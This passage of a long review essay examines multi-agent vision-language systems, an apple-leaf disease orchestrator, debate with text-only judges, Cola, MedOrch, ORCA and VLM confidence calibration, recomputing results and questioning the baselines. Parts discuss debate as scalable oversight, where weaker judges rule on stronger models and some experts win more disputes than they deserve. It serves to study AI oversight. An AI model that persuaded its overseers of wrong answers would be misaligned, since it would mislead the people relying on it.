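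The other problem is that the abbreviation "CG" has two meanings in the paper. In the methods section it is the consistency gap, the share of images on which an agent changes its answer when the prompt is reworded. In the results it is the confidence gap, the difference between mean confidence on right and on wrong answers. The reported values, 0.030 and 0.009, match the second meaning (0.890 minus 0.860, and 0.950 minus 0.941), although a table note in Roumeliotis and colleagues' July version labels them consistency gaps. This matters because a small consistency gap is good but a small confidence gap is bad. If the orchestrator received Qwen's 0.009 labelled as a consistency gap, the value would have looked like a sign of exceptional reliability.

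Even a flawless profile of this kind has limited use, because it describes the agent and so gives the same numbers for every leaf. The best use of such profiles is to follow the better agent, which would have scored 140 here.

The group also intended a low trust score to trigger a second look at doubtful cases. Both agents had low trust scores, so all 160 images got a second look.

### Retrieved examples and a second look

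The search for similar leaves uses CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of 512 numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. A database holds the lists for reference photographs whose categories are known. For a new leaf, the system treats the lists as vectors, scales each to length 1, measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and finds the $k$ most similar references. To score a category, it adds up the similarities of the retrieved references in that category and divides by the total for all $k$.

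Roumeliotis and colleagues print a sample output in which scab scores 0.5005, healthy 0.3996 and rust 0.0999. These are almost exactly five, four and one out of ten, as they would be if the ten nearest references were about equally similar to the leaf. In that case, weighting by similarity gives nearly the same score as a simple count.

Each agent next receives its earlier answer and the retrieved material, and either keeps or changes its answer. In the log where Qwen first answered scab and GPT-4o answered rust, the search returned rust with a score of 1.0. The orchestrator sent both agents the same message, which asked them to reconsider in light of the search but told them they didn't have to change their answers. Qwen switched to rust and raised its confidence from 0.85 to 0.95. GPT-4o kept rust and raised its confidence from 0.85 to 1.0.

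The orchestrator then chose rust with a confidence of 0.975, on the grounds that the two agents had reached the diagnosis "independently". But both had received the same search result, and Qwen had changed its answer after reading it. An agent that merely repeats a search result adds no evidence of its own, like the followers of Goldman's guru, but the orchestrator counted it as a second opinion.

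Revision helped both agents a great deal overall, but GPT-4o changed a right answer to a wrong one on 3 images, and Qwen did so on 22. Qwen was right on only 72 test images in the first configuration, so it may have lost nearly a third of its right answers this way, though it gained many more.

The group also counted the images on which an agent was advised to reconsider but repeated its answer. GPT-4o did this on 20 images and was right on 3 of them, while Qwen did it on 47 and was right on 5. Roumeliotis and colleagues take these low success rates as a reason to treat the search and the second look as authoritative. However, the counts are hard to interpret. They can't include every unchanged answer, because GPT-4o was right on more than half of the leaves at the first attempt and changed only three of those answers to wrong ones. They probably cover only cases in which the search contradicted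 the agent. For GPT-4o, the 17 wrong answers it repeated and the 3 right answers it changed to wrong ones add up to exactly its 20 final errors. For Qwen, the same sum is 42 plus 22, or 64, but it made only 43 final errors, so at least one of the Qwen counts must be wrong or mean something else.

### Where the 77.94% improvement came from

The 77.94% improvement in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is relative. The orchestrator's accuracy rose from 48.13% in the first configuration to 85.63% in the third, a gain of 37.5 percentage points. The number of images it answered correctly rose from 77 to 137, and the extra 60 are about 78% of 77.

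Most of the rise came from better answers by the agents. GPT-4o's revised answers were right on 49 more images than its answers in the first configuration, and Qwen's were right on 45 more. A judge that settled every dispute by coin toss would therefore have gone from an expected 81.5 right answers to 128.5, a gain of 47. Only the other 13 images of the orchestrator's gain came from choosing better between the agents, which took it from 4.5 images below the coin's expected score to 8.5 above it.

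GPT-4o's revised answers, with no orchestrator choosing between them and Qwen's, scored 87.50%. It isn't clear how much of that accuracy came from GPT-4o and how much from the search it consulted. None of the three configurations tests the search alone, so it may have been about as accurate as the agents that used it. The paper describes the agents as receiving similar reference examples, but the logged search result is only a category and a score. If the agents saw only a result like "rust, 1.0", they may have copied it rather than learned to recognise the disease better from similar photographs.

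*SAGE* (2026) found that reference material can also help a newer model working alone, with no orchestrator or second agent. It tested Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, on diseases of soybean, corn, tomato and mango. With only the photograph and a list of possible diseases, Sonnet was right on 31.1% of the soybean images and 42.0% of the corn images. Adding written descriptions of each disease's symptoms raised these figures to 45.2% and 51.1%. When the model could also choose and examine up to eight labelled reference photographs, one at a time, the average gain across the four crops reached 16.2 percentage points. The test sets were small, with 40 to 88 images per crop, and the results may overstate the benefit because a vision-language model had already removed photographs that didn't fit the symptom descriptions.

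Roumeliotis and colleagues have a reasonable case for their system as a whole. It brought untrained agents most of the way to fine-tuned accuracy, with 1.3 times the processing time of the zero-shot version. The paper reports that the system achieved over 77% of the possible gain, but its counts show a gain of 60 images out of a possible 79, or 76%. They argue that fine-tuning would be too expensive for a system with hundreds of agents, since each would need its own search for good training settings. Qwen's search took 50 trials.

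The paper's claim that the system needs no labelled training data is too strong, because the profiles required labels for 512 images and the search requires labelled references. In this trial, fine-tuning GPT-4o on those same 512 images took about half an hour, cost $47.53 and produced an agent that was right 98.13% of the time.

### The orchestrator sided more often with the weaker agent

In the third configuration, the orchestrator's final answer differed from GPT-4o's on 36 images and was right on 16 of them. It differed from Qwen's on 22 and was right on 21. Roumeliotis and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator clearly outperforms Qwen in disputes and surpasses GPT-4o nearly half the time. They take this as support for arbitration over simple majority voting.

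These counts must refer to the agents' revised answers. The orchestrator was right on 137 images and GPT-4o's answers in the first configuration were right on only 91, so the two would have to differ on at least 46 images, more than the 36 counted. GPT-4o's revised answers were right on 140 images, three more than the orchestrator's. Of the 36, then, GPT-4o must have been right on 19 and the orchestrator on 16, with both wrong on the remaining one. By the same reasoning, Qwen was right on one of the 22.

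The orchestrator was therefore right where GPT-4o was wrong on 16 images, and wrong where GPT-4o was right on 19. "Nearly half" is accurate, but always deferring to GPT-4o would have given the correct answer on three more images. That difference is well within chance, since two equally good models would split 35 images at least that unevenly about 74% of the time. The orchestrator's 21-to-1 lead over Qwen is far larger than chance would explain. Majority voting is not a useful comparison with only two agents.

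When the orchestrator's prediction differs from GPT-4o's but not from Qwen's, it has chosen Qwen's prediction over GPT-4o's. By the counts, it did this on 14 more images than it did the reverse. This is surprising, because GPT-4o scored better on every measure in the trust profile. It also contradicts the paper's statement that the profiles led the orchestrator to give GPT-4o's predictions more weight.

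If the orchestrator always returned one of the two revised answers, the published counts are enough to reconstruct all 160 cases:

| Revised answers | Images | Orchestrator right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 100 | 100 |
| Same answer, wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Different answers, only GPT-4o right | 40 | 21 |
| Different answers, only Qwen right | 17 | 16 |
| Different answers, neither right | 1 | 0 |

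The orchestrator picked correctly on 37 of the 57 images where exactly one agent was right, or 65%. Coin flips would do that well only about 2% of the time, so its choices contained some information about which agent was right. But to beat GPT-4o, it had to exceed the $b/(b+c)$ threshold, which here is 40/57, or 70%.

The table also shows why the orchestrator did worse than GPT-4o. It sided with Qwen on 16 of the 17 images where only Qwen was right, but also on 19 of the 40 where only GPT-4o was right. It was therefore about twice as likely to side with Qwen when Qwen was right as when GPT-4o was. That signal would have been useful if the two agents had been equally good. But GPT-4o was right 2.35 times as often as Qwen on these images, so a likelihood ratio of 2 wasn't enough to justify overruling GPT-4o.

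An ideal selector would have scored 157, the same as the fine-tuned GPT-4o. The orchestrator made 23 errors, and GPT-4o's revised answer was right on 19 of those leaves. By this reconstruction, the agents shared a wrong answer on only two images. In this configuration, choosing the wrong agent therefore caused far more errors than confident agreement on a wrong label, which the paper identifies as the main remaining failure.

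The reconstruction could be slightly off if the orchestrator sometimes gave a third answer, such as one suggested by the search. Any correct third answers would make its record in choosing between the two agents worse than the table shows. They would not change the 14-image lean towards Qwen.

### Why the explanations may not be to blame

The trial can't establish that Qwen's explanations misled the orchestrator. Qwen was still the more confident agent after revision, with a mean confidence of 0.916 against 0.890, and the orchestrator may have been relying on those scores. Qwen also reports first in the printed log, so a general preference for the first report would also make the orchestrator favor Qwen. And the explanation for each leaf wasn't much longer than a sentence, which gave the orchestrator little text to be misled by.

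Separating these causes would require giving o3-mini the same pairs of reports without the explanations, then without the confidences, and then in reverse order. None of the three configurations does any of this. The paper is also inconsistent about what the orchestrator used in the first configuration. The methods section describes it weighing the explanations and confidences together, while the discussion describes it deciding on confidence alone.

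The third configuration has a similar problem, because it introduced the trust profiles, the search and the second look together. The rise in the agents' own accuracy must come from the search and the second look, since the profiles went to the orchestrator. But the results cannot show whether the profiles improved the orchestrator's choices, worsened them or had no effect. The orchestrator's better record against a coin toss could also have come from a different mix of disputes, since the agents' revisions changed which leaves they disagreed about.

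The trial tested only one orchestrator, now nearly two years old, on 160 images of one crop in four categories. Roumeliotis and colleagues suggest that a stronger orchestrator, such as o3-pro, might do better.

In the follow-up, Sapkota and colleagues showed the arbiter the leaf image. On the public collection, with 27 categories and 252 test images, the best arbiter, Gemma 4 E4B, raised accuracy from 63.9% to 68.5%. Arbitration made little difference on two sets of field photographs, where the agents were already nearly perfect. Accuracy with arbitration was 99.3% on one set, against the best agent's 99.8%, and 98.9% on the other, against 98.3%.

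These results fit the idea that an arbiter needs the image, but they don't prove it, because almost everything else changed too. The agents were image classifiers trained on each dataset. They gave the arbiter calculated probabilities for the disease categories, whereas GPT-4o and Qwen had written their own confidence scores. They also gave no explanations.

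## Trials in which a text-only judge improved on its vision agents

Other groups got better results than the apple-leaf trial did. The fullest test is a May 2025 debate study by Adhikari and Lapata. Their judge never received the image, but it was right on about 60% of the questions the vision agents disputed. The best of the four agents was right on 55% of the disputes it took part in.

### From debates about stories to debates about pictures

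The design comes from experiments with text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue for different answers to a question about a long story. The judge could not read the story, and the debates helped weaker judges find the right answer. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues read the two studies as showing that debate helps a judge that lacks the debaters' information, but that a judge that already has it does not reliably do better with debate than by answering alone.

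A judge without the image lacks information. Debaters in the story experiments could show the judge some of the evidence by quoting passages, but a vision agent can only describe what it sees, and a false description reads much like a true one.

Adhikari and Lapata also changed how the debaters get their positions. In the text experiments, debaters often had to defend an answer the experimenters assigned. In their trials, each expert defends the answer it gave, and a debate takes place only when two experts answer differently. No expert therefore defends a wrong answer on purpose, though many do so by mistake.

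The four experts were open VLMs of about 7 billion parameters: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. They formed six pairs and answered questions from three benchmarks. MME has yes-or-no questions about pictures, MMMU has college-level questions with figures, and MathVista has mathematical questions. On average, a pair disagreed on about 28% of questions in MME, 59% in MMMU and 50% in MathVista. These disagreements led to about 8,700 debates in all. The judge was a Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters that had been trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, but had not been trained as a judge.

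Each debate has two rounds. In the first, each expert lists what it observes in the image and builds an argument from those observations. In the second, each expert reads its opponent's argument, looks at the image again and replies. The judge then rules based on the transcript and the experts' general descriptions of the image.

A debate between vision agents can give a text-only judge very little evidence. In one published debate, two Molmo models disagreed over whether a shaded map gave Georgia more hospital beds per million people than New Jersey. In the first round, the expert that answered "no" described Georgia as the darker state, but in the second round it described New Jersey as darker. The expert that answered "yes" made the opposite switch, and both kept their answers. A careful reader can tell that neither expert is reliable, but not which state is darker.

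### How the judge scored the arguments

The judge's prompt, which draws on research into argument quality, tells it to list every premise and to rate it from 1 to 3 on four criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The premise counts for or against the answer |
| Acceptability | It fits common sense and the same expert's other premises |
| Credibility | It is detailed and comes from the image itself |
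| Consistency | It fits the same expert's description of the image |

The judge discards any premise that scores below 3 on relevance, acceptability or credibility, checks the rest against the expert's own description, and then answers the question. On multiple-choice questions, it may choose an option that neither expert defended.

None of these scores measures whether a premise is true. The consistency score compares an expert's premises only with that expert's own description, so an expert that misreads the image the same way twice gets full marks. In the leaf example, agent A's mistaken report of olive-brown spots could score 3 throughout. More detailed premises get a higher credibility score whether or not the details are correct. The judge is also supposed to lower this score for premises that come from the description and not from the image, but it can hardly tell which are which without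 seeing the image.

The consistency check can still expose a careless expert. In a sample verdict, the question was whether a picture had fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. One expert counted two gray cars and one minivan, and concluded that two was less than one. The judge did not address this error in its scoring, but marked the expert down because its description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge then ruled for the other expert, saying that only that expert's premises scored high in every respect, although it had just given those premises a 2 for acceptability. The written scores may therefore not show what decided the verdict.

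### Accuracy before and after the debates

Adhikari and Lapata compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for its answer and the judge asks it probing questions. Consultancy also ran for two rounds and covered the same disputed questions. Each row of the table averages over the disputes in which that expert took part:

| Expert | Expert's own answers | Judge after debate | Gain from debate, in points | Judge after consultancy |
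|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 28.6 | 46.5% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 13.4 | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 5.5 | 59.9% |

The most striking figure, the 28.6-point gain for Molmo-O, is also the least informative, because Molmo-O was usually the weaker debater and a judge that simply followed Molmo-O's opponent would also have shown a large gain. The last row compares the judge with the best agent, and there the judge gained 5.5 points. An average pair disagreed on a little under 40% of all the questions, so this amounts to about two points over the full benchmarks.

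Even so, the judge did much better than guessing. It averaged 59%, while a coin toss between the two answers would score 42%, the average of the experts' own accuracies in the table. At most one of two different answers can be right, so an ideal selector would score the sum of the experts' accuracies, or about 84%. If the judge always chose one of the two answers, it picked correctly in about 70% of the disputes in which one expert was right, compared with 65% in the reconstruction of the apple-leaf trial.

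For Qwen2.5-VL, consultancy scored 59.9% and debate 60.5%, so adding an opponent helped little when the judge was already questioning the strongest expert.

The weaker experts did need opponents. Adhikari and Lapata call an expert "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it is right. The word doesn't imply intent, since every expert was defending its own answer. In consultancy, all the experts except Qwen2.5-VL were mostly deceptive. In debate, an expert's win rate roughly matched its accuracy and rose with it, although LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate.

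A judge can match each expert's win rate to its accuracy without being good at deciding individual disputes. If one expert is right in 60 of 100 yes-or-no disputes and the other in 40, a judge that ignored the arguments and awarded the first expert 60 wins at random would match both rates. It would be right only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always backing the first expert would be right 60% of the time.

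Debate also worked badly for pairs of very unequal experts, such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME, because the $b/(b+c)$ threshold is high for such pairs. Across MME, Qwen2.5-VL was right on 82.9% of questions and Molmo-O on 70.1%. If they disagreed on 30% of the questions, then in every 100 questions Qwen2.5-VL alone was right on about 21 and Molmo-O alone on about 9. The judge would have had to be right in 71% of the disputes just to match Qwen2.5-VL. On MathVista, where Qwen2.5-VL was less than two points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision, the judge would have had to be right in only a little over half.

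### Choosing an answer or working it out

The judge that Adhikari and Lapata present as weaker than the experts is weaker only in that it cannot see images. It has more than four times as many parameters as any of the experts and was trained in reasoning, so it may have solved some of the problems itself.

One MMMU question printed in the paper asks how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. Anyone who knows that the formula is C₇H₅NO₃S can answer without the picture. Each molecule needs three oxygen atoms, so twelve are enough for four molecules, and there are enough of the other atoms to make four. A judge can answer this correctly from its knowledge of chemistry, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can choose between vision agents.

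The judge also improved on Molmo-O in the consultancy trials. Molmo-O was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions, but the judge was right on 46.5% after hearing only Molmo-O. In at least 15.8% of these disputes, the judge reached the right answer by rejecting the only one it had heard argued. Finding the argument unconvincing was enough on a yes-or-no question, but on a multiple-choice question the judge also had to find the right option itself. Adhikari and Lapata also found the judge especially valuable on MMMU, where all the vision agents did poorly and reasoning mattered most.

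The study does not report two comparisons that would help to separate these abilities. In one, the judge would receive the image descriptions but no arguments, and in the other, the four experts would vote.

The judge's verdicts were also useful for training. The same language model rewrote each verdict as an explanation of the picture, under instructions to write as if it could see the image. Training an older VLM, LLaVA-1.5, on the explanations from debates raised its average accuracy on benchmarks outside its training from 45.3% to 52.1%. Explanations from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%, although there were twice as many of them. The same model wrote both sets, so its reasoning ability alone can't explain the difference, and the debates must have given it better material.

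Adhikari and Lapata warn that a "very eloquent model that generates hallucinatory descriptions" can lead the judge to a false conclusion. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, or finding better ways to tie arguments to visual evidence. Their results do not show how often such descriptions won a debate.

### Newer judges in text debates

Studies from 2026 suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only the solver, adding the critic improved the judgments by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings. These included Gemini 3.1 Pro with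 Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In the other two pairings it made no difference. (The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.)

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and took the critic's disagreement on trust. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But a judge without the image has to take the agents' observations on trust, so it would often be unable to check their claims.

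Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments. If the same is true of pictures, the second round of Adhikari and Lapata's debates may have contributed little.

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The drop could be due to chance, and the gain is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. Human judges, who knew less to begin with, improved from 41% to 58%.

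### Cola

Cola is the oldest and simplest of the systems. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a language model a caption and an answer from each of two small VLMs, OFA and BLIP, labeled with the VLM's name. The language model, usually FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, also received the question and any answer options. It could not query the VLMs, and neither VLM received the other's output.

They tested an untrained version, which saw two solved examples in its prompt, and a version trained on each benchmark. For most benchmarks, the comparison is an average of the two VLMs' predictions:

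| Benchmark | Comparison | Untrained Cola | Trained Cola |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA: outside knowledge, with options | Averaging, 56.6% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| OK-VQA: outside knowledge, no options | Averaging, 39.2% | 39.4% | 62.4% |
| VQA v2: general questions | Averaging, 68.0% | 69.1% | 83.7% |
| VSR: spatial relations | Averaging, 51.4% | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| GQA: objects and relations | OFA alone, 58.0% | not tested | 60.3% |
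| CLEVR: computer-drawn shapes | Better VLM alone, 33.7% | 34.4% | 54.3% |

On A-OKVQA, OFA, the better VLM, scored 54.8% alone, more than 15 points below even untrained Cola. But the comparison favours Cola because FLAN-T5 could read the answer options, whereas the VLMs received the question without them and a program matched their free-form answers to the nearest option. In one case OFA answered "boating", which was not an option, and trained Cola correctly chose "kayaking". A-OKVQA also tests common sense and outside knowledge, and an 11-billion-parameter language model has more of both than VLMs with under half a billion parameters. Untrained Cola gained much less where there were no options or where the questions were mostly about what was visible.

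A test with three sizes of OFA on A-OKVQA was fairer because it included a majority vote. The best of the three agents scored 45.8% and the vote scored 46.7%. Untrained Cola scored 49.4%, 3.6 points above the best agent and 2.7 above the vote. Trained Cola scored 54.3%.

Chen and colleagues found that removing the VLMs' answers from the trained model's input reduced accuracy much more than removing their captions did. The captions are the closest thing Cola has to explanations, so explanations of this kind were not its main source of accuracy. Removing the VLMs' names from their answers lowered the untrained version's accuracy from 70.4% to 67.6%. Swapping the names at test time also lowered the trained version's accuracy, so it had evidently learned when to follow BLIP and when to follow OFA. Training had given it something like a record of each VLM's reliability, which most orchestrators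 lack.

Training may also have taught the judge which answers are common for which questions, regardless of what the VLMs output. Training a model on the questions and options alone would measure this effect, but every published comparison includes at least one VLM's output.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version to write a rationale before its answer. Its accuracy on A-OKVQA was 74.3%, compared with 77.7% without the rationale. They suggest that the rationales in the training data were too short and too descriptive to teach useful reasoning.

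### MedOrch

MedOrch, from August 2025, is by a different Chen and colleagues. It resembles the apple-leaf system more closely, because a language model with no training for the task reads the answers and reasoning of VLMs that have all seen the same image. The main version had three experts of 32 to 34 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-Next and HuatuoGPT-Vision, which specialises in medicine. The text-only Qwen2.5-32B acted as both mediator and judge.

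The mediator reads the experts' first answers and decides whether they need discussion. If so, it tells each expert what the others concluded, points out the conflict and asks one detailed question. Each expert looks at the image again and revises its answer. The judge then reads the whole exchange. It is prompted to infer which answer the mediator would most likely choose, rather than simply to give the correct answer.

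| Test set | Best of the three experts | Vote | Judge without the mediator | Full MedOrch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 68.99% | 65.63% | 69.71% | 73.32% |
| VQA-RAD | 75.70% | 72.51% | 69.72% | 79.28% |
| PathVQA | 64.85% | 63.14% | 60.63% | 64.82% |
| PMC-VQA | 50.05% | 46.00% | 48.75% | 50.50% |
| Average of the four | 64.34% | 61.82% | 62.20% | 66.98% |

No expert was best on every set, so the average for the best expert is HuatuoGPT-Vision's. MedOrch's average was 2.6 points higher than that and 5.2 points higher than voting's. Most of that average gain comes from the two smallest sets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Their percentages are consistent with totals of 416 and 251 questions, so the gains there are 18 and 9 questions. On PathVQA, which has 3,391 questions, MedOrch got one fewer right than the best expert. If every question in the four sets counts equally, MedOrch's lead over HuatuoGPT-Vision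 is about 1.8 points.

The judge beat the best expert when a mediator asked the experts follow-up questions. When the judge read only their first answers, it did worse than the best expert and barely better than a vote. But the table compares MedOrch with the experts' first answers, not their revised ones. If the mediator's questions raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's own accuracy to 67%, the judge added nothing. In the apple-leaf trial's third configuration, GPT-4o's revised answers were better than the orchestrator's final ones.

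To rule out the possibility that the experts were merely conforming to the majority, Chen and colleagues ran a version with only HuatuoGPT-Vision and LLaVA-Next, where no majority can form. The pair scored 64.3% on PathVQA, compared with 62.6% for HuatuoGPT-Vision alone and 53.8% for LLaVA-Next alone. This is good evidence that the better expert can gain from a much weaker partner, but it doesn't rule out deference, because the mediator introduces itself to each expert as the "final authority" and then reports that a colleague disagrees.

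In their sample case, one expert first reported nothing abnormal in a slide of breast tissue. After being told that the other two had found cancer, it reported large irregular nuclei and many dividing cells. Another expert, asked to justify its diagnosis, replied that it couldn't give details without referring to the image, but kept its diagnosis. The judge correctly chose cancer and cited the consensus.

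Accuracy also depended on which language model acted as judge. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell to 62.0% on PathVQA and 43.4% on PMC-VQA, below the best expert on each dataset. The published comparisons do not include a judge that receives the experts' answers without their reasoning, so they don't measure what the explanations contributed.

### ORCA

In the systems described so far, the judge mostly rules on finished arguments. In *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025), the judge investigates by questioning one large VLM and three smaller vision models (the object detector DETR and two compact VLMs, PaliGemma and BLIP). The judge is an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, used without further training, that can accept images but here receives only text.

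The main task is to decide whether a given object is in the picture. When the vision models disagree, the agent asks the large VLM to describe the object and turns the description into new questions for all the models. For example, if the VLM reports a person in a brown shirt, the agent may ask what is wearing a brown shirt. If the VLM hallucinated the person, the other models may not find the shirt. The agent repeats this for up to three rounds and uses hand-written rules about each model's strengths and weaknesses.

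On three sets of 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, ORCA raised the accuracy of the large VLM Qwen-VL-Chat from 86–90% to 92–94%. It raised the accuracy of mPLUG-Owl, which was close to guessing on its own, from 54% to 95% on the easiest set.

These gains are measured against the large VLM, which may not be the best agent. On the easiest set, ORCA scored 94.7%, 93.7% and 94.0% with three different large VLMs, whose own accuracies were 54%, 75% and 90%. ORCA's score hardly depended on which large VLM it used, so the three smaller models probably supplied most of the evidence. Yu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of each smaller model or of a vote. DETR, which was built to detect objects, might have come close to ORCA's score by itself. ORCA also took about 33 times as long as the large VLM alone.

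### Later trials with text-only reviewers

*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, December 2025) tested text-only models as reviewers of GPT-4o's solutions to problems from children's mathematics competitions. Reviewers rated the solutions and gave feedback over several rounds, then a statistical vote, not a language model, picked the final answer. Accuracy was 47.7% when GPT-4o reviewed its own solutions and 51.5% when two text-only models, o1-mini and Phi-4, reviewed them. Cherian and colleagues conclude that models without vision are useful for visual problems.

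Their own breakdown weakens this conclusion. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.6% on the problems without a picture, which make up about three in ten, but only from 38.4% to 39.7% on those with one. Most of the improvement therefore came from problems that the reviewers could read in full.

The skin-lesion trial by Zhao and colleagues more directly tests a judge that reads opposing arguments, but its baseline was the judge's own model working alone rather than the best available agent.

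### Why the apple-leaf orchestrator did worse

The task probably explains much of the difference in results. Naming a leaf disease from four options depends mostly on the colour and shape of spots, and o3-mini could not use reasoning to recover a detail that the agents had misreported. Many of the questions in the debate study, and the ones on which untrained Cola did best, also called for knowledge or reasoning that a language model can supply itself. ORCA is the main exception, since finding an object is purely a matter of perception, but its agent could keep asking for new observations.

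In the first configuration, the apple-leaf agents reported once, in about a sentence. MedOrch is the cleanest evidence that an exchange helps, because the same judge and experts did worse than the best expert until an exchange was added, and then did better than that expert. An exchange is not enough by itself, since the apple-leaf orchestrator still did worse than GPT-4o in the third configuration, where its agents took a second look with the help of an image search.

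Only the trained version of Cola used a judge trained for the role. The judges in the debate study, MedOrch and ORCA were untrained, as was o3-mini, the orchestrator in the apple-leaf trial. Still, o3-mini could have used the kind of knowledge about its agents that Cola gained about its two VLMs in training. In its third configuration, o3-mini had a statistical profile of each agent, but it sided more often with the weaker one.

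The choice of baseline exaggerates some of the contrast. The first apple-leaf orchestrator beat Qwen-2.5-VL alone by five images, but it did not beat GPT-4o, which was 12 points better than Qwen and therefore hard for any judge to beat by choosing between the two. The more successful systems also had difficulty when one agent was far ahead of the others. On a larger medical benchmark, a MedOrch team of 7-billion-parameter experts beat its best member on six of eight types of image. The exceptions were retinal scans and ultrasound, where HuatuoGPT-Vision was more than 20 points ahead of the other experts. On ultrasound, it scored 76.4% alone, while the team scored 60.3%.

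## Whether confidence scores and explanations separate right answers from wrong ones

An orchestrator can choose badly because it misreads the agents' reports, or because the reports contain little that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The trials described so far score only the final choice, so their results don't show which cause is responsible. Other studies have examined the confidence scores and explanations directly.

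### How well reported confidence matches accuracy

The overconfident agents of the apple-leaf trial were typical of their time. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested ten VLMs on five benchmarks and found an ECE above 0.25 in most cases. These are some of their results on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
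|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56.0% | 0.111 | 0.671 |
| o4-mini | 52.4% | 0.327 | 0.851 |
| o1 | 51.0% | 0.447 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0% | 0.535 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 40.8% | 0.580 | 0.988 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24.9% | 0.660 | 0.909 |

The last column is the highest mean confidence each model could have had, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. Most of these models, though not o3, were overconfident at nearly every confidence level, which puts their mean confidence close to that limit. The most accurate model therefore averaged no more than 0.671, while the smaller Qwen model, which got three out of four problems wrong, probably averaged about 0.9. A judge that compared their confidence scores directly would tend to side with Qwen. Having one well-calibrated agent doesn't help such a judge, and that agent may even lose more disputes because it reports lower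 confidence.

Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's calibration to its training in reasoning with images. But o4-mini had the same kind of training and was much worse on this benchmark, and both models come from OpenAI, so the cause is uncertain.

They also gave the models the same problems as text and as images. Calibration was usually worse with images. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, and the larger Qwen model's was 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text. Results from text questions may therefore make a vision agent look better calibrated than it is.

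The best recent test of reported confidence used only text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing would, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model at the time, which scored 0.367. A builder therefore can't assume that a reported confidence of 90% is equally reliable from two current models.

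### Confidence scores that hardly vary

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-2B to name the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. The model received each photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage, such as blur and low light, at three strengths. Its mean reported confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest photographs it was right 22% of the time, no better than guessing, and its mean confidence was still 0.87.

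Ferdous compared the model's reported confidence with the mean probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. On moderately dark photographs, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.61 for reported confidence, and the difference was similar with heavy blur. A builder who runs an open model can read token probabilities and pass them to the orchestrator without extra computation.

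The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model made only about eight errors on the moderately dark photographs and one on the undamaged ones, so these AUROCs depend on very few wrong answers. Only the darkest photographs led to many errors (78), and there token probability scored 0.62, lower than reported confidence at 0.68.

### Confidence barely depends on the explanation

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's confidence reflects how sound its explanation is. They used Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which first described the image, then reasoned, answered and gave a confidence score from 0 to 10.

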